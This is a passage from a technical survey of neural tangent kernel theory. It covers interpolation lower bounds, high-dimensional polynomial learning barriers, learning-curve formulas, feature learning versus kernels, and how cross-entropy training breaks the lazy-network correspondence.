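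Trained networks behave similarly. Mallinar and colleagues flipped a share of the training labels in a two-class version of CIFAR-10 and trained wide residual networks to fit all the labels. The error on clean test labels increased with the share of flipped labels, and levelled off above zero as the training set grew from 5,000 to 40,000 images. A three-layer network failed to learn even a constant label from 360,000 noisy examples on the sphere in ten dimensions. On a different image task, however, networks came close to zero error when training was stopped early. These experiments do not show that the networks trained lazily, so the agreement with kernel theory is suggestive at most.

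### Lower bounds for interpolation in a fixed dimension

Bartlett and colleagues report a theorem by Rakhlin and Zhai showing that, in a fixed dimension, more data does not remove the harm from interpolation. The theorem covers the Laplace kernel in odd dimension $d$ with label noise of $\pm1$. With probability tending to 1 as the sample grows, the interpolant's excess risk stays above a positive constant that depends on $d$. This holds for any length scale of the kernel, even one chosen after seeing the data.

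The RKHS of the Laplace kernel is closely related to that of the ReLU tangent kernel, but the two kernels have different norms and hence different interpolants. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, prove a lower bound that is insensitive to this difference. It covers every interpolant whose norm is at most $\gamma$ times the smallest possible. For functions with $r$ square-integrable derivatives, where $r$ lies between $d/2$ and $3d/4$, the excess risk of all such interpolants is at least

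$$C\,\gamma^{-2d/(2r-d)}$$

with high probability once $n$ is large enough. The constant $C$ does not depend on $n$. When two kernels have the same RKHS, their norms differ by at most a constant factor, so the minimum-norm interpolant for one kernel is nearly minimal for the other.

The decay of the ReLU tangent kernel corresponds to $r=(d+1)/2$, which lies in the permitted range for odd $d\ge3$. The bound is then $C\gamma^{-2d}$. In three dimensions, doubling $\gamma$ makes the bound 64 times smaller, but it does not shrink with more data.

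The proof constructs an interpolant from narrow bumps around the training points and calculates its norm, which bounds the norm of every near-minimal interpolant. A function with such a bounded norm cannot move away from a noisy label too abruptly, so around each of a constant fraction of the training points it must stay wrong over a region of volume about $1/n$. Together these regions occupy a constant share of the input space.

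The theorem requires two square-integrable derivatives in three dimensions. A finite ReLU network lacks these because it has kinks, so the lower bound applies to the network only through the reverse error inequality. Carrying over the lower bound is easier than carrying over a convergence rate, because the gap only has to stay below a constant. Lai and colleagues bound the gap at all training times and conclude that wide ReLU networks with one-dimensional inputs generalise badly when trained until they fit noisy labels.

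### When the dimension grows with the data

In high dimension the number of examples may be far too small for these limits to matter. Bartlett and colleagues describe a theorem by Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai for kernels that are functions of the inner product $x\cdot x'/d$, with inputs whose coordinates are independent. If $n$ lies between $d^{\,\ell}$ and $d^{\,\ell+1}$ for a whole number $\ell$, the variance of the interpolant is at most of order

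$$\tau^2\left(\frac{d^{\,\ell}}n+\frac n{d^{\,\ell+1}}\right).$$

This has the same form as $k/n+n/R_k$. The roughly $d^{\,\ell}$ polynomials of degree up to $\ell$ make up the simple part, and the polynomials of higher degree supply the spikes, with an effective rank of about $d^{\,\ell+1}$. Because the features are not independent, the linear theorem does not apply, so the proof controls the eigenvalues of the polynomial features directly.

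With $d=100$, and ignoring constants, the bound is $0.2\tau^2$ at 1,000 examples, about $\tau^2$ at 10,000 and $0.2\tau^2$ again at 100,000. Overfitting is therefore benign only if $n$ stays far from every whole power of $d$ as both grow and the target is smooth enough for the bias to vanish.

For $n$ proportional to $d$, one can see directly where the ridge penalty comes from. The kernel of a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights is $u/4+u^2/2\pi+\dots$, where $u$ is the inner product of two inputs of length 1. Two random inputs in high dimension are nearly perpendicular, so $u$ is about $1/\sqrt d$ and the kernel is close to $u/4$. On the diagonal, where $u=1$, the kernel equals $\tfrac12$ instead of $\tfrac14$. Apart from a small constant in every entry, this gives

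$$K\approx\tfrac14XX^\top+\tfrac14I ,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs. The curvature of the kernel supplies the penalty, and it also keeps the smallest eigenvalue near $\tfrac14$ or above. In a fixed dimension that eigenvalue shrinks towards zero.

When the kernel matrix has a larger smallest eigenvalue, results transfer to a network with fewer neurons. For smooth activations and Gaussian inputs, Bartlett and colleagues bound the gap between a network and its linearised model by a quantity of order $\sqrt{n^5/(md^4)}$ throughout training. The variance bound is smallest at $n=d^{3/2}$, where it is of order $d^{-1/2}$. The squared gap is smaller than this if $m\gg d^4$, which for $d=100$ and 1,000 examples means more than $10^8$ neurons, ignoring constants. The transfer also requires replacing the network's random kernel with its infinite-width limit.

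### Staying close until the network has fitted the noise

An early-stopped network has to stay close to the kernel predictor only while it learns the signal. For a theorem about interpolation to carry over, the network must also stay close while it fits the noise, which takes much longer. Label noise spreads evenly over the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix. By time $t$, kernel gradient flow has fitted a fraction $1-e^{-\kappa_it/n}$ of the noise along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\kappa_i$, and this fraction is at most $\kappa_it/n$. For the two-layer ReLU kernel above, the eigenvalues average $\tfrac12$, so the average fraction is at most $t/2n$, and fitting half of the noise takes until at least $t=n$. With 1,000 examples, that is ten times the best stopping time of 100 in the earlier example with $b=2$ and $s=1$.

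Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, prove that for any fixed, bounded kernel, fitting a fixed fraction of the noise takes an expected time of order at least $n$, even if the stopping time is chosen from the data. The gap bound of Zhou and colleagues for early stopping stops being useful at roughly that time.

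The interpolant divides each component of the labels by the corresponding kernel eigenvalue, so the components along the smallest eigenvalues, which take longest to fit, are also the most sensitive to changes in the kernel. If the kernel drifts enough to raise an eigenvalue from 1 to 1.01, the coefficient falls by about 1%, but if the same drift raises an eigenvalue from 0.01 to 0.02, the coefficient halves. The signal usually lies along the large eigenvalues, so a drift that hardly affects an early-stopped predictor can completely change the spikes that fit the noise.

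Checking the training outputs would not reveal the problem, because once both predictors fit every label, they differ only on other inputs. Park and colleagues also prove that under benign overfitting, a predictor's error against the true function tends to $\tau$ on the training inputs but to zero on new inputs. Measurements at the training inputs therefore cannot replace measuring the gap on new ones.

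### Theorems about trained networks

Some theorems treat the trained network directly. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Deep Neural Networks under Lazy Training*, consider deep ReLU networks that classify two clusters of inputs, with a share $\eta$ of the labels flipped. The networks train lazily on the logistic loss with one pass of stochastic gradient descent. The theorem assumes that the tangent kernel is larger on average for two inputs from the same cluster than for two from different clusters, by at least $C_N$. With high probability over the starting weights, the share of new labels that the network gets wrong is then at most

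$$\eta+\exp\!\left(-c\left(\frac{n\,\eta_{\rm step}(1-2\eta)\,C_N}{\mathrm{Lip}}\right)^2\right),$$

where $\eta_{\rm step}$ is the step size, $c$ depends on the shape of the clusters, and $\mathrm{Lip}$ is the largest slope of the trained network as a function of its input. The classifier approaches the noise rate $\eta$, which is as well as one can do when a share $\eta$ of the new labels is also wrong.

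This is easier in classification than in regression, because noise that shifts the network's output without changing its sign does not affect the classification error. The error bound applies after a single pass through the data, while a separate argument shows that training can make the loss on the noisy labels arbitrarily small. Together, the two results establish benign overfitting only if both hold for the same weights.

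Zhu and colleagues also give a regression theorem for $n$ proportional to $d$, with inputs uniform on the sphere and a target in the RKHS. Their bound closely follows the error inequality, with two terms for the variance of kernel regression, one for its bias, and others for the initial output and the difference between the network and the kernel. For large $n$ and $d$, the bound is of order $\tau^2$ plus a term for the initial output. They count this as benign overfitting, but in the sense used here the result only rules out catastrophic overfitting, because the bound still includes a constant multiple of the noise.

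Another problem with this theorem is that it relies on a lower bound for the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, growing like $n/d$, to make the difference between the network and the kernel vanish. For a three-layer network with 100 times as many examples as dimensions, the bound is about 5.5. But every diagonal entry of the matrix is 3, and the smallest eigenvalue cannot exceed their average. The eigenvalue bound is therefore wrong in that range, so the regression theorem is not reliable there either.

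Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2024), in *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, avoid the comparison with kernel regression. They compare the trained network $\hat f_t$ with an ideal network $f_t$ that has the same architecture but trains on the whole population instead of the sample:

$$\|\hat f_t-f^*\|\le\|\hat f_t-f_t\|+\|f_t-f^*\| .$$

The inputs are uniform on the sphere, and the labels lie between $-1$ and $1$. The target may be any bounded function, whether or not it lies in the RKHS. For large enough $n$, $m$ and $d$, they conclude that at some time both the training error and the excess risk fall below a chosen $\epsilon$. The dimension $d$ needs to grow only logarithmically.

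It is hard to see how the network could fit the noise under these conditions. The theorem gives a training time of order $d\log(1/\epsilon)$, which is 92 for $d=20$ and $\epsilon=0.01$. With 10,000 examples and the kernel scale used above, a lazily trained network would have fitted at most about 1% of the noise by then, even though the paper's loss makes training twice as fast. Multiplying the training time by a constant would not be enough as $n$ grows, because the time needed to fit the noise is proportional to $n$. Either the theorem needs a dimension nearly proportional to the sample size, or its scaling hides a factor that is.

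### Putting the spikes into the kernel

The lower bounds for a fixed dimension apply to a kernel that stays the same, up to its length scale, as $n$ grows. One way to avoid them is to add a spike to a smooth kernel and narrow it as $n$ grows. If the spike has height $\rho$ and is narrower than the distance between any two training inputs, it adds $\rho I$ to the kernel matrix and almost nothing to the kernel between new and training inputs. The minimum-norm interpolant is then the ridge regression solution for the smooth kernel with $n\lambda=\rho$, plus a narrow correction at each training input.

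In the two-point example with labels 2 and 0, adding a spike of height 0.5 to the Laplace kernel gives the ridge predictor with $\lambda=0.25$, plus a spike at each input. The ridge predictor's fitted values are 1.29 and 0.17, and the spikes add 0.71 at the first input and subtract 0.17 at the second, so the sum fits both labels exactly. As the spikes narrow, its excess risk approaches that of ridge regression, 0.206, compared with 0.329 for the interpolant without spikes. This is consistent with the bound of Karhadkar and colleagues, because the interpolant's norm in the fixed space grows without limit relative to the smallest norm of any interpolant in that space. The factor $\gamma$ grows with it, and the lower bound vanishes.

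According to Park and colleagues, Haas and colleagues (2023) proved that interpolation with such kernels can be consistent in a fixed dimension, meaning that its excess risk tends to zero. Haas and colleagues also obtained networks with tangent kernels of this kind by adding small high-frequency fluctuations to the activation function. Their proofs concern the kernel predictor, which describes an infinitely wide network, and their evidence for finite-width networks is experimental.

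In their paper on localised initialisation, Park and colleagues keep the ordinary ReLU activation and put the spikes into the starting weights instead. They use a two-layer network with trained biases and mirrored initialisation. A tiny share of the neurons start with Gaussian weights and are active over broad regions. Each of the others is active only on a small cap of the sphere around a random centre. The cap size depends on $n$ and $d$ but not on the data.

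When the training inputs are far enough apart, the local neurons act on each input separately, and the expected kernel matrix is a multiple of $G+rI$, where $G$ is the kernel matrix of the broad neurons and the mixture of neurons determines $r$. Kernel gradient flow then converges to the ridge regression solution with penalty $\lambda=r/n$, plus spikes. Because each cap covers only a small part of the sphere, the root-mean-square size of the spikes on a new input is at most $\sqrt{na^{d-1}}$, where $a$ is twice the cap radius.

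The main theorem holds for inputs uniform on the sphere, labels between $-1$ and 1, and any fixed regression function. With probability tending to 1, the training error and the excess risk of the finite network are both small at all sufficiently late times. The weights converge, and the limiting network fits every label exactly and has an excess risk that also tends to 0. If the regression function lies in the RKHS of the broad neurons' kernel, a suitable choice of $r$ gives an excess risk of order $n^{-1/2}$.

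The statistical half of the proof uses standard ridge regression theory, but showing that the finite network stays close to the kernel at all times required a new argument. If the inputs are separated, the construction fixes the smallest eigenvalue in advance, so this eigenvalue does not depend on the closest pair of inputs. Each local neuron affects at most one training input, which limits how far the neuron can move and reduces the required width.

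The prescribed settings are extreme. For 1,000 examples in three dimensions with $r=\sqrt n$, the caps have a radius of about $5\times10^{-5}$, and only about one neuron in 20 billion starts with Gaussian weights. The spikes then have a root-mean-square size of at most 0.0035 on new inputs. The sufficient width is of order $n^{10}=10^{30}$ neurons, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and the training time grows like $n^3$.

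Park and colleagues also calculated the kernel flow numerically in three dimensions, for a linear target with noise of $\pm\tfrac14$. The excess risk late in training fell from 14% of the noise variance at 250 examples to 0.55% at 4,000. They evaluated the kernel predictor and did not train networks. The theorem requires choosing the caps before training, and it remains open whether a network that starts without them could develop similar localised features.

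## Carrying over predictions and lower bounds for high-dimensional data

Convergence rates for a fixed input dimension are of little practical use in a hundred dimensions or more. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, therefore let the sample size grow as a power of the dimension. In this setting, regression theory gives the kernel predictor's error on each particular target, up to a vanishing correction. Both lower and upper bounds can then carry over to the network.

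### A barrier at each polynomial degree

Suppose the inputs are uniform on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. Every function on the sphere is a sum of mutually orthogonal polynomial components of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on. If a kernel depends only on the inner product of its two inputs, rotating both inputs does not change it. These polynomial components are then its eigenfunctions, and all components of the same degree share one eigenvalue. The number of independent components of degree $\ell$ is

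$$N_\ell=\frac{2\ell+d-2}{\ell}\binom{\ell+d-3}{\ell-1}\approx\frac{d^{\,\ell}}{\ell!} .$$

For $d=100$ this gives 100 linear, 5,049 quadratic and 171,600 cubic components.

Ghorbani and colleagues prove that if $n$ lies between $d^{\,\ell}$ and $d^{\,\ell+1}$, and not too close to either, the excess risk of kernel ridge regression is

$$\|\hat f-f^*\|^2\approx\|f^*_{>\ell}\|^2 ,$$

where $f^*_{>\ell}$ is the part of the target with degree above $\ell$. The predictor learns everything up to degree $\ell$ and nothing beyond it. The approximation error is a vanishing fraction of $\|f^*\|^2+\tau^2$.

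The lower bound is the stronger half of this result because it covers every kernel predictor $\sum_{i=1}^n a_i\,k(x,x_i)$, even if the coefficients $a_i$ are chosen with full knowledge of the target. It therefore still applies if the loss, penalty or stopping time changes. Intuitively, 20,000 functions centred on random points cannot closely approximate a given direction in a space of 171,600 dimensions. The upper bound holds for any sufficiently small penalty, including none, so interpolation is benign here.

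The theorem applies to fully connected networks of any depth, because their infinite-width tangent kernel is rotation-invariant when the initial weights are independent Gaussians whose variance depends only on the layer. For instance, with inputs of norm $\sqrt d$, no such network in the lazy regime can predict $x_1^3-3x_1$ better than a constant does until $n$ is close to $d^3$. A two-layer ReLU network without biases cannot learn a cubic component with any amount of data, because its kernel lacks the odd powers above the first. Ghorbani and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by using the shifted activation $\max(u-0.5,0)$.

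With 20,000 examples in 100 dimensions, $n$ is between $d^2$ and $d^3$, so the theorem suggests that a kernel learns quadratic targets and fails on cubic ones. But its upper bound requires $n$ to be well above $d^2\log d$, which is about 46,000. Calculating the error at 20,000 examples requires a formula that does not take the dimension to infinity.

### Predicting the learning curve from the spectrum

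Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derive such a formula, and Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, reach an equivalent one by a simpler route. The formula extends the previous section's result for fitting pure noise to any target and ridge penalty. The shares $L_j=\mu_j/(\mu_j+\kappa)$ are the same, but $\kappa$ now solves

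$$n=\sum_jL_j+\frac{n\lambda}{\kappa} .$$

For a target with coefficients $c_j$, the average excess risk is

$$\frac{n}{n-\sum_jL_j^2}\Big(\sum_j(1-L_j)^2c_j^2+\tau^2\Big)-\tau^2 .$$

The table applies the formula to $d=100$, with noiseless labels, no penalty and targets of variance 1. Degrees 0 to 4 contribute equally to the kernel's value at identical inputs, $k(x,x)$.

| Examples | Linear target | Quadratic target | Cubic target |
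|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 1.07 |
| 20,000 | below 0.001 | 0.16 | 1.04 |
| 200,000 | below 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.41 |

So 20,000 examples are enough to learn most of a quadratic target, and 46,000 reduce its error to 0.04. On the cubic target, 20,000 examples give a slightly larger error than predicting zero everywhere. Simon and colleagues explain this as overfitting, since with few examples the predictor wrongly fits the cubic signal with components that the kernel learns more easily. The cubic error has fallen substantially by 200,000 examples, well short of $d^3=1{,}000{,}000$, because the relevant number is $N_3=171{,}600$.

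These predictions are approximations. Bordelon and colleagues replace the average of a ratio by the ratio of two averages, and Simon and colleagues use the Gaussian approximation mentioned in the previous section. But Simon and colleagues also prove an exact result about learnability, which they define for a function $f$ of mean square 1 as the average of $f(x)\hat f(x)$ over new inputs, where $\hat f$ is the predictor trained on noiseless values of $f$. The learnabilities of any complete set of orthogonal functions sum to $n$ without a penalty and to less than $n$ with one. The sum without a penalty is $n$ because interpolation with a kernel is a projection onto an $n$-dimensional space.

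This gives a lower bound for the cubic target without taking any limit. On average over training sets, symmetry makes every cubic function equally learnable. No eigenfunction has negative learnability, so the learnability of each cubic function is at most $20{,}000/171{,}600=0.117$. The mean squared error is at least the square of one minus the learnability, so here it is at least $(1-0.117)^2=0.78$.

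Both groups compared the formula with trained networks:

- Bordelon and colleagues used inputs in 30 dimensions and targets of a single degree. The errors of a two-layer network with 10,000 neurons followed the predicted curves, as did those of a four-layer network with 500 neurons per layer. The agreement extended to a target generated by another network, and to 8,000 MNIST images with the eigenfunctions computed numerically.
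- Simon and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 500 neurons on artificial data and on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also found good agreement, and in one experiment it persisted down to a width of 20.

These widths are far smaller than those the proofs require, which is good evidence that the proven bounds on the network-to-kernel gap are pessimistic. But the experiments are easy cases. Bordelon and colleagues used noiseless labels, and some of the comparisons by Simon and colleagues used only 8 or 64 examples.

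Without label noise or a penalty, Bordelon and colleagues' formula gives an excess risk of about $n^{-sb}$, where $b$ is the eigenvalue decay exponent and $s\le2$ is the smoothness of the target. With $b=2$ and $s=1$ this is $n^{-2}$, compared with $n^{-2/3}$ for noisy labels and early stopping. For a wide network to keep the faster rate, its gap from kernel regression would have to shrink like $1/n$ instead of $n^{-1/3}$.

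### How wide the linearised network must be

The results so far concern the infinite-width kernel. A finite network's linearised model has finitely many features, which can limit its accuracy. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*, determine when this happens for networks that train only their output weights, so that each of the $m$ neurons supplies one fixed random feature. Under conditions that hold for uniform inputs on the sphere, the error depends on the smaller of $m$ and the number of examples $n$. If $m$ exceeds $n$ by a factor of a small power of $n$, the model matches kernel ridge regression and more neurons barely help. If $m$ is smaller than $n$ by such a factor, the model behaves as though it had only about $m$ examples. For instance, with 20,000 examples in 100 dimensions, 1,000 random features would capture only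 the linear part of a target.

Training the input weights instead gives $d$ parameters per neuron, so far fewer neurons are enough. For this tangent model, Montanari and Zhong (2022), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, prove that once $md$ exceeds $n$ by logarithmic factors,

$$\text{excess risk}=\text{excess risk of the infinite-width kernel}+O\!\left(\big(\|f^*\|^2+\tau^2\big)\sqrt{\frac{n}{md}}\right)$$

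up to logarithms. The result holds for any ridge penalty, including none, and for inputs uniform on the sphere. The sample size must again stay away from whole powers of $d$ above the first. In the running example, $md=n$ at 200 neurons. To bring the square root down to 0.1 takes 20,000 neurons, ignoring logarithms.

Their proof shows that both models behave like ridge regression on polynomials of degree up to $\ell$, with a built-in penalty like the one in the previous section. For ReLU neurons and $n$ well below $d^2$, interpolation with the tangent model amounts to fitting a linear function $\beta\cdot x$ by minimising $\frac1d\sum_i(y_i-\beta\cdot x_i)^2+\|\beta\|_2^2$. For 4,000 examples in 500 dimensions, a linear target of variance 1 and noise variance 0.25, their formula gives an excess risk of about 0.043, of which 0.017 is bias and 0.027 comes from the noise. In experiments with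 these values, the tangent model closely matched linear ridge regression with the corresponding penalty.

The test error behaves very differently around $md=n$, where parameters and examples are equal in number. With 20-dimensional inputs, Montanari and Zhong found a sharp peak near this point, and the error fell rapidly when either number grew. At the peak the model has barely enough parameters to fit every label, the smallest eigenvalues of the kernel matrix are close to zero, and fitting the noise takes very large weights. For $p>n$ independent Gaussian features of equal strength, noise adds about $\tau^2\,n/(p-n)$ to the excess risk. With 1,000 examples this is $10\tau^2$ at 1,100 features, $\tau^2$ at 2,000 and $0.11\tau^2$ at 10,000. Near the peak, even a network that follows its linearised model perfectly is far from the infinite-width kernel.

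All of these counts are for the linearised model. The trained network follows that model only if it has a large output factor or the much greater widths calculated earlier.

### What a lazy network inherits

By the error inequality, the network's root error is at least the kernel's root error minus the gap, so the kernel's lower bounds carry over to the network when the gap is small. In the cubic example, the kernel's root error is at least 0.88. If the gap is 0.1, the network's root error is at least 0.78, and its excess risk at least 0.61. The gap and the root errors here are root mean squares over both training sets and inputs. Conversely, a network that reached an excess risk of 0.1 on this target would have a root error of 0.32, so it would be at least 0.56 away from the kernel predictor and could not have trained lazily.

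Parities are an extreme case. The inputs are lists of $d$ signs, and the label is the product of some of them. Under a rotation-invariant kernel the $2^d$ possible parities are the eigenfunctions. For the product of all $d$ signs, with $d$ odd, Simon and colleagues derive

$$\text{error}\ge\Big(1-\frac{n}{2^{d-1}}\Big)^2 .$$

With 31 signs, reaching an error of 0.25 takes at least 540 million examples. The derivation uses their approximate formula in one step, to show that the full parity is the least learnable of the odd parities.

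For sparse parities, where only a few signs matter, symmetry alone gives a lower bound on the error. There are 161,700 ways to choose three signs out of 100, and the resulting parities all have the same learnability under the kernel, averaged over training sets. With 20,000 examples, each has a learnability of at most 0.124 and hence an error of at least 0.77.

A tiny network can represent the same function exactly. If $u$ is the sum of the three relevant signs, their product is

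$$-1+\sigma(u+3)-2\sigma(u+1)+2\sigma(u-1)$$

with $\sigma$ the ReLU, which takes three neurons with biases and a constant in the output. The formula proves only that good weights exist. Whether gradient descent finds them from few examples is a separate and harder question.

### Targets that feature learning makes cheaper

The cleanest proof that training can find such weights is for a target that is itself a single neuron, $f^*(x)=\sigma(w_*\cdot x)$ with $w_*$ of length 1. Ghorbani and colleagues cite a theorem that, under technical conditions on $\sigma$, gradient descent on a single neuron with the same activation reaches a prediction error of order $(d\log d)/n$ once $n$ exceeds a constant times $d\log d$. By contrast, unless $\sigma$ is a polynomial, a rotation-invariant kernel's error stays above a positive constant when $n$ grows as any fixed power of $d$.

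That constant can be small. For a ReLU neuron, about 73% of the variance is linear, 23% is quadratic and only 3% has higher degree. With 20,000 examples in 100 dimensions, the barrier would keep a kernel from learning only about 3% of the variance, though it may not yet have learned all of the quadratic part either. The separation matters in practice when much of the target's variance has high degree. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019) points out that low-degree polynomials cannot express even one ReLU neuron if its weights are large enough.

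Finite lazy networks also need more neurons. According to Ghorbani and colleagues, even with unlimited data, the tangent model with trained input weights cannot fit cubic components until $m$ is well above $d^2$. Their example is the target $\sum_i(x_i^3-3x_i)$, which a network with order $d$ neurons can approximate well. In simulations with 30 and 50 dimensions, the tangent model never beat a constant prediction on this target. When they instead aligned each neuron's input weights with one coordinate axis and fitted only the output weights, the error fell well below that of the constant prediction. This shows how much suitable features can help, although Ghorbani and colleagues chose the axes knowing the target.

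In 2019 they knew of no general proof that gradient descent finds the right directions for functions of several directions. More recent work has gone a long way towards one:

- *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) treats a function of one direction, $f^*(x)=g(w_*\cdot x)$, with Gaussian inputs and a two-layer network that trains in two stages. If the lowest non-constant component of $g$ has degree $q$ (its information exponent) and the highest has degree $p$, about $d^{\,q/2+2}$ examples are enough, compared with $d^{\,p}$ for a kernel.
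- *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) studies gradient descent on functions of a few directions when $n$ is proportional to $d$, and predicts the ratio $n/d$ at which a network begins to find them.
- *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) shows that networks can learn typical functions of this kind from close to the smallest sample that any method could use.

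The network's advantage in the first of these results depends on the target. With $d=100$, $q=2$ and $p=6$, the sample counts are $10^6$ for the network and $10^{12}$ for the kernel. But for a purely cubic $g$, $q=p=3$, and the network's bound of $d^{3.5}$ is worse than the kernel's $d^3$. The network's bound is only an upper limit, so it does not show that the network needs more data.

*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) finds a similar contrast for models that infer a function from examples in their input, without changing their weights. The kernel version needs on the order of $d^{\,\ell}$ examples to recover the degree-$\ell$ part, while the feature-learning version needs only on the order of $d$ for all degrees together. But more examples always improve the kernel version's predictions, whereas they can make the feature-learning version's predictions worse.

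### When kernels keep up

Real data are rarely uniform on a sphere, and kernels do well on some image tasks. In a 2020 paper, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, explain this by supposing that the directions that matter for the target are also the directions in which the inputs vary most. In their model, the target depends on $d_0$ of the $d$ directions. The inputs have variance $r^2$ per coordinate in those directions and 1 in the others. The polynomial barrier then holds with $d$ replaced by the effective dimension

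$$d_{\rm eff}=\max\!\big(d_0,\;d/r^2\big).$$

The table gives the resulting sample sizes for $d=1{,}024$ and $d_0=16$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Variance $r^2$ | $d_{\rm eff}$ | Examples for degree 2 | Examples for degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | $10^6$ | $10^{12}$ |
| 8 | 128 | 16,000 | $3\times10^8$ |
| 64 | 16 | 256 | 66,000 |

At $r^2=64$ the kernel does as well as it would using only the 16 directions that matter. The proof requires a kernel that is smooth even at identical inputs, which formally excludes ReLU tangent kernels. Nevertheless, in simulations with ReLU activations, $d=1{,}024$ and $d_0=16$, the kernel's error curves for different $r$ nearly coincided once Ghorbani and colleagues rescaled the sample size by the effective dimension. A trained network with 4,096 neurons had a much lower error that depended less on $r$ but still rose as $r$ fell, which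 the researchers could not explain.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, where low frequencies carry most of the variation in the images and probably most of the information about the class. On the original images, a two-layer network, its linearised versions and the infinite-width kernels had similar accuracy. When the researchers added noise to the high frequencies in both training and test images, the accuracy of the kernels and linearised models fell much faster than the network's. The same happened when they replaced the low frequencies with noise, which forced every method to rely on the high ones. It also happened on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network and its tangent kernel. These experiments support the explanation qualitatively, but they do not measure an effective dimension for the images.

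One can also design a kernel to suit the target. Total learnability cannot exceed $n$, so a kernel can only do better on some functions by doing worse on others, and the aim is to favour functions that resemble the target. For example, a kernel that uses only the 16 relevant coordinates has an input dimension of 16 from the start.

Another option is to learn the directions from the data. The average gradient outer product is the average of $\nabla\hat f(x)\,\nabla\hat f(x)^\top$ over inputs, where $\hat f$ is a fitted kernel predictor. Its largest eigenvectors are the directions in which the predictor changes most, and the kernel can be refitted using mainly those directions. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves that this matrix recovers the relevant directions when the target depends on only a few. If the target has a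 quadratic part that reveals them, the first fit may need only enough data to learn that part, and the refit can then learn the higher-degree parts in only those few dimensions. The lower bounds for a fixed rotation-invariant kernel do not cover the refit, because its kernel depends on the labels. A guarantee for the refitted predictor does not carry over to a lazy network, because the network's kernel is fixed by its random initial weights.

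## Recognising training choices that break the correspondence

The bounds in the previous sections mostly assume squared loss, small steps, fixed depth and no weight decay. Common training recipes violate these assumptions, sometimes all at once, and widening the network does not always help. In the coupling argument, the training error decays exponentially, so the weights move only a short distance and the kernel stays close to its infinite-width limit. Cross-entropy loss, large steps, great depth and weight decay each break this argument at a different point.

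### Cross-entropy loss

For two classes with labels $\pm1$, cross-entropy is the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-yf})$, which approaches zero only if the output grows without limit. Suppose there is one training example, with label 1, a starting output of zero and a kernel value fixed at 1. Under gradient flow,

$$\frac{df}{dt}=\frac1{1+e^{f}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad f+e^{f}=1+t .$$

Under the logistic loss, the output is 4.6 at $t=100$ and 13.8 at $t=10^6$, and the weights of the linearised model have moved the same distance. Under the squared loss, the output and the distance would both have converged to 1. The logistic error signal $1/(1+e^f)$ shrinks like $1/t$ instead of exponentially, so the path of the weights is infinitely long and the third step of the coupling proof fails.

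In a network of width $m$, the weights can move by order $\sqrt m$ before the gradients change much. If the output grows like $\ln t$, the weights take a time exponential in $\sqrt m$ to move that far. By this estimate, the correspondence lasts a very long time in wide networks but eventually breaks down at any finite width.

Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, prove that the breakdown is unavoidable for fully connected and residual ReLU networks. At every finite width, the kernel differs from its infinite-width limit by at least $\lambda_0/2n^2$ for some pair of inputs at some time during training, where $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix. The proof is by contradiction. If the kernel always stayed closer than that, the smallest eigenvalue of its matrix would stay positive. Training would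 then drive the loss to zero and the outputs at the training inputs to infinity, which cannot happen in these networks unless the kernel grows too.

With 1,000 examples and $\lambda_0=0.05$, the number is only $2.5\times10^{-8}$, a drift that would hardly matter. But the argument also shows the stronger result that the kernel cannot stay bounded while its smallest eigenvalue stays away from zero. Whether the kernel grows to infinity is still open. In the experiments, the kernel kept changing. A network of width 2,000 trained on six points of a circle with alternating labels had growing outputs at all six points, and the kernel values of a network of width 500 that separated odd from even MNIST digits kept drifting over 100,000 epochs.

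The sign that the correspondence is breaking is an output that keeps growing long after the network classifies every training example correctly. This growth does not affect results that cover a limited training time, such as the margin bounds of Ji and Telgarsky.

*The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* gives two ways to keep such a network lazy for all time. One is to add a penalty $\tfrac\beta2\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ on the distance from the starting weights. Gradient flow never increases the penalised loss, so at all times

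$$\|\theta_t-\theta_0\|\le\sqrt{2L(\theta_0)/\beta} .$$

If the network's output starts at zero, the average logistic loss starts at $\ln2\approx0.69$, so for $\beta=0.01$ the weights move a distance of at most 11.8 at any network width. In the example with one training point, the output settles at 3.36.

The other way is to use targets that give every class a positive probability, as label smoothing does. A target probability of 0.95 puts the best output at $\ln19\approx2.9$ instead of infinity. The required width increases as the smoothing gets weaker. On the same MNIST task, the kernel diverged with ordinary labels, moved noticeably and then settled with label smoothing, and stayed almost constant with $\beta=0.01$, even in a fairly narrow network. The guarantee concerns the outputs before softmax turns them into probabilities, and the tangent kernel of the probabilities does change.

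With the penalty, the lazy network approximates the function $g$ that minimises

$$C\big(g(X)\big)+\tfrac\beta2\|g-f_0\|^2_{\rm RKHS},$$

where $C$ is the cross-entropy on the training set. This is penalised kernel logistic regression, so its error needs a bound of its own.

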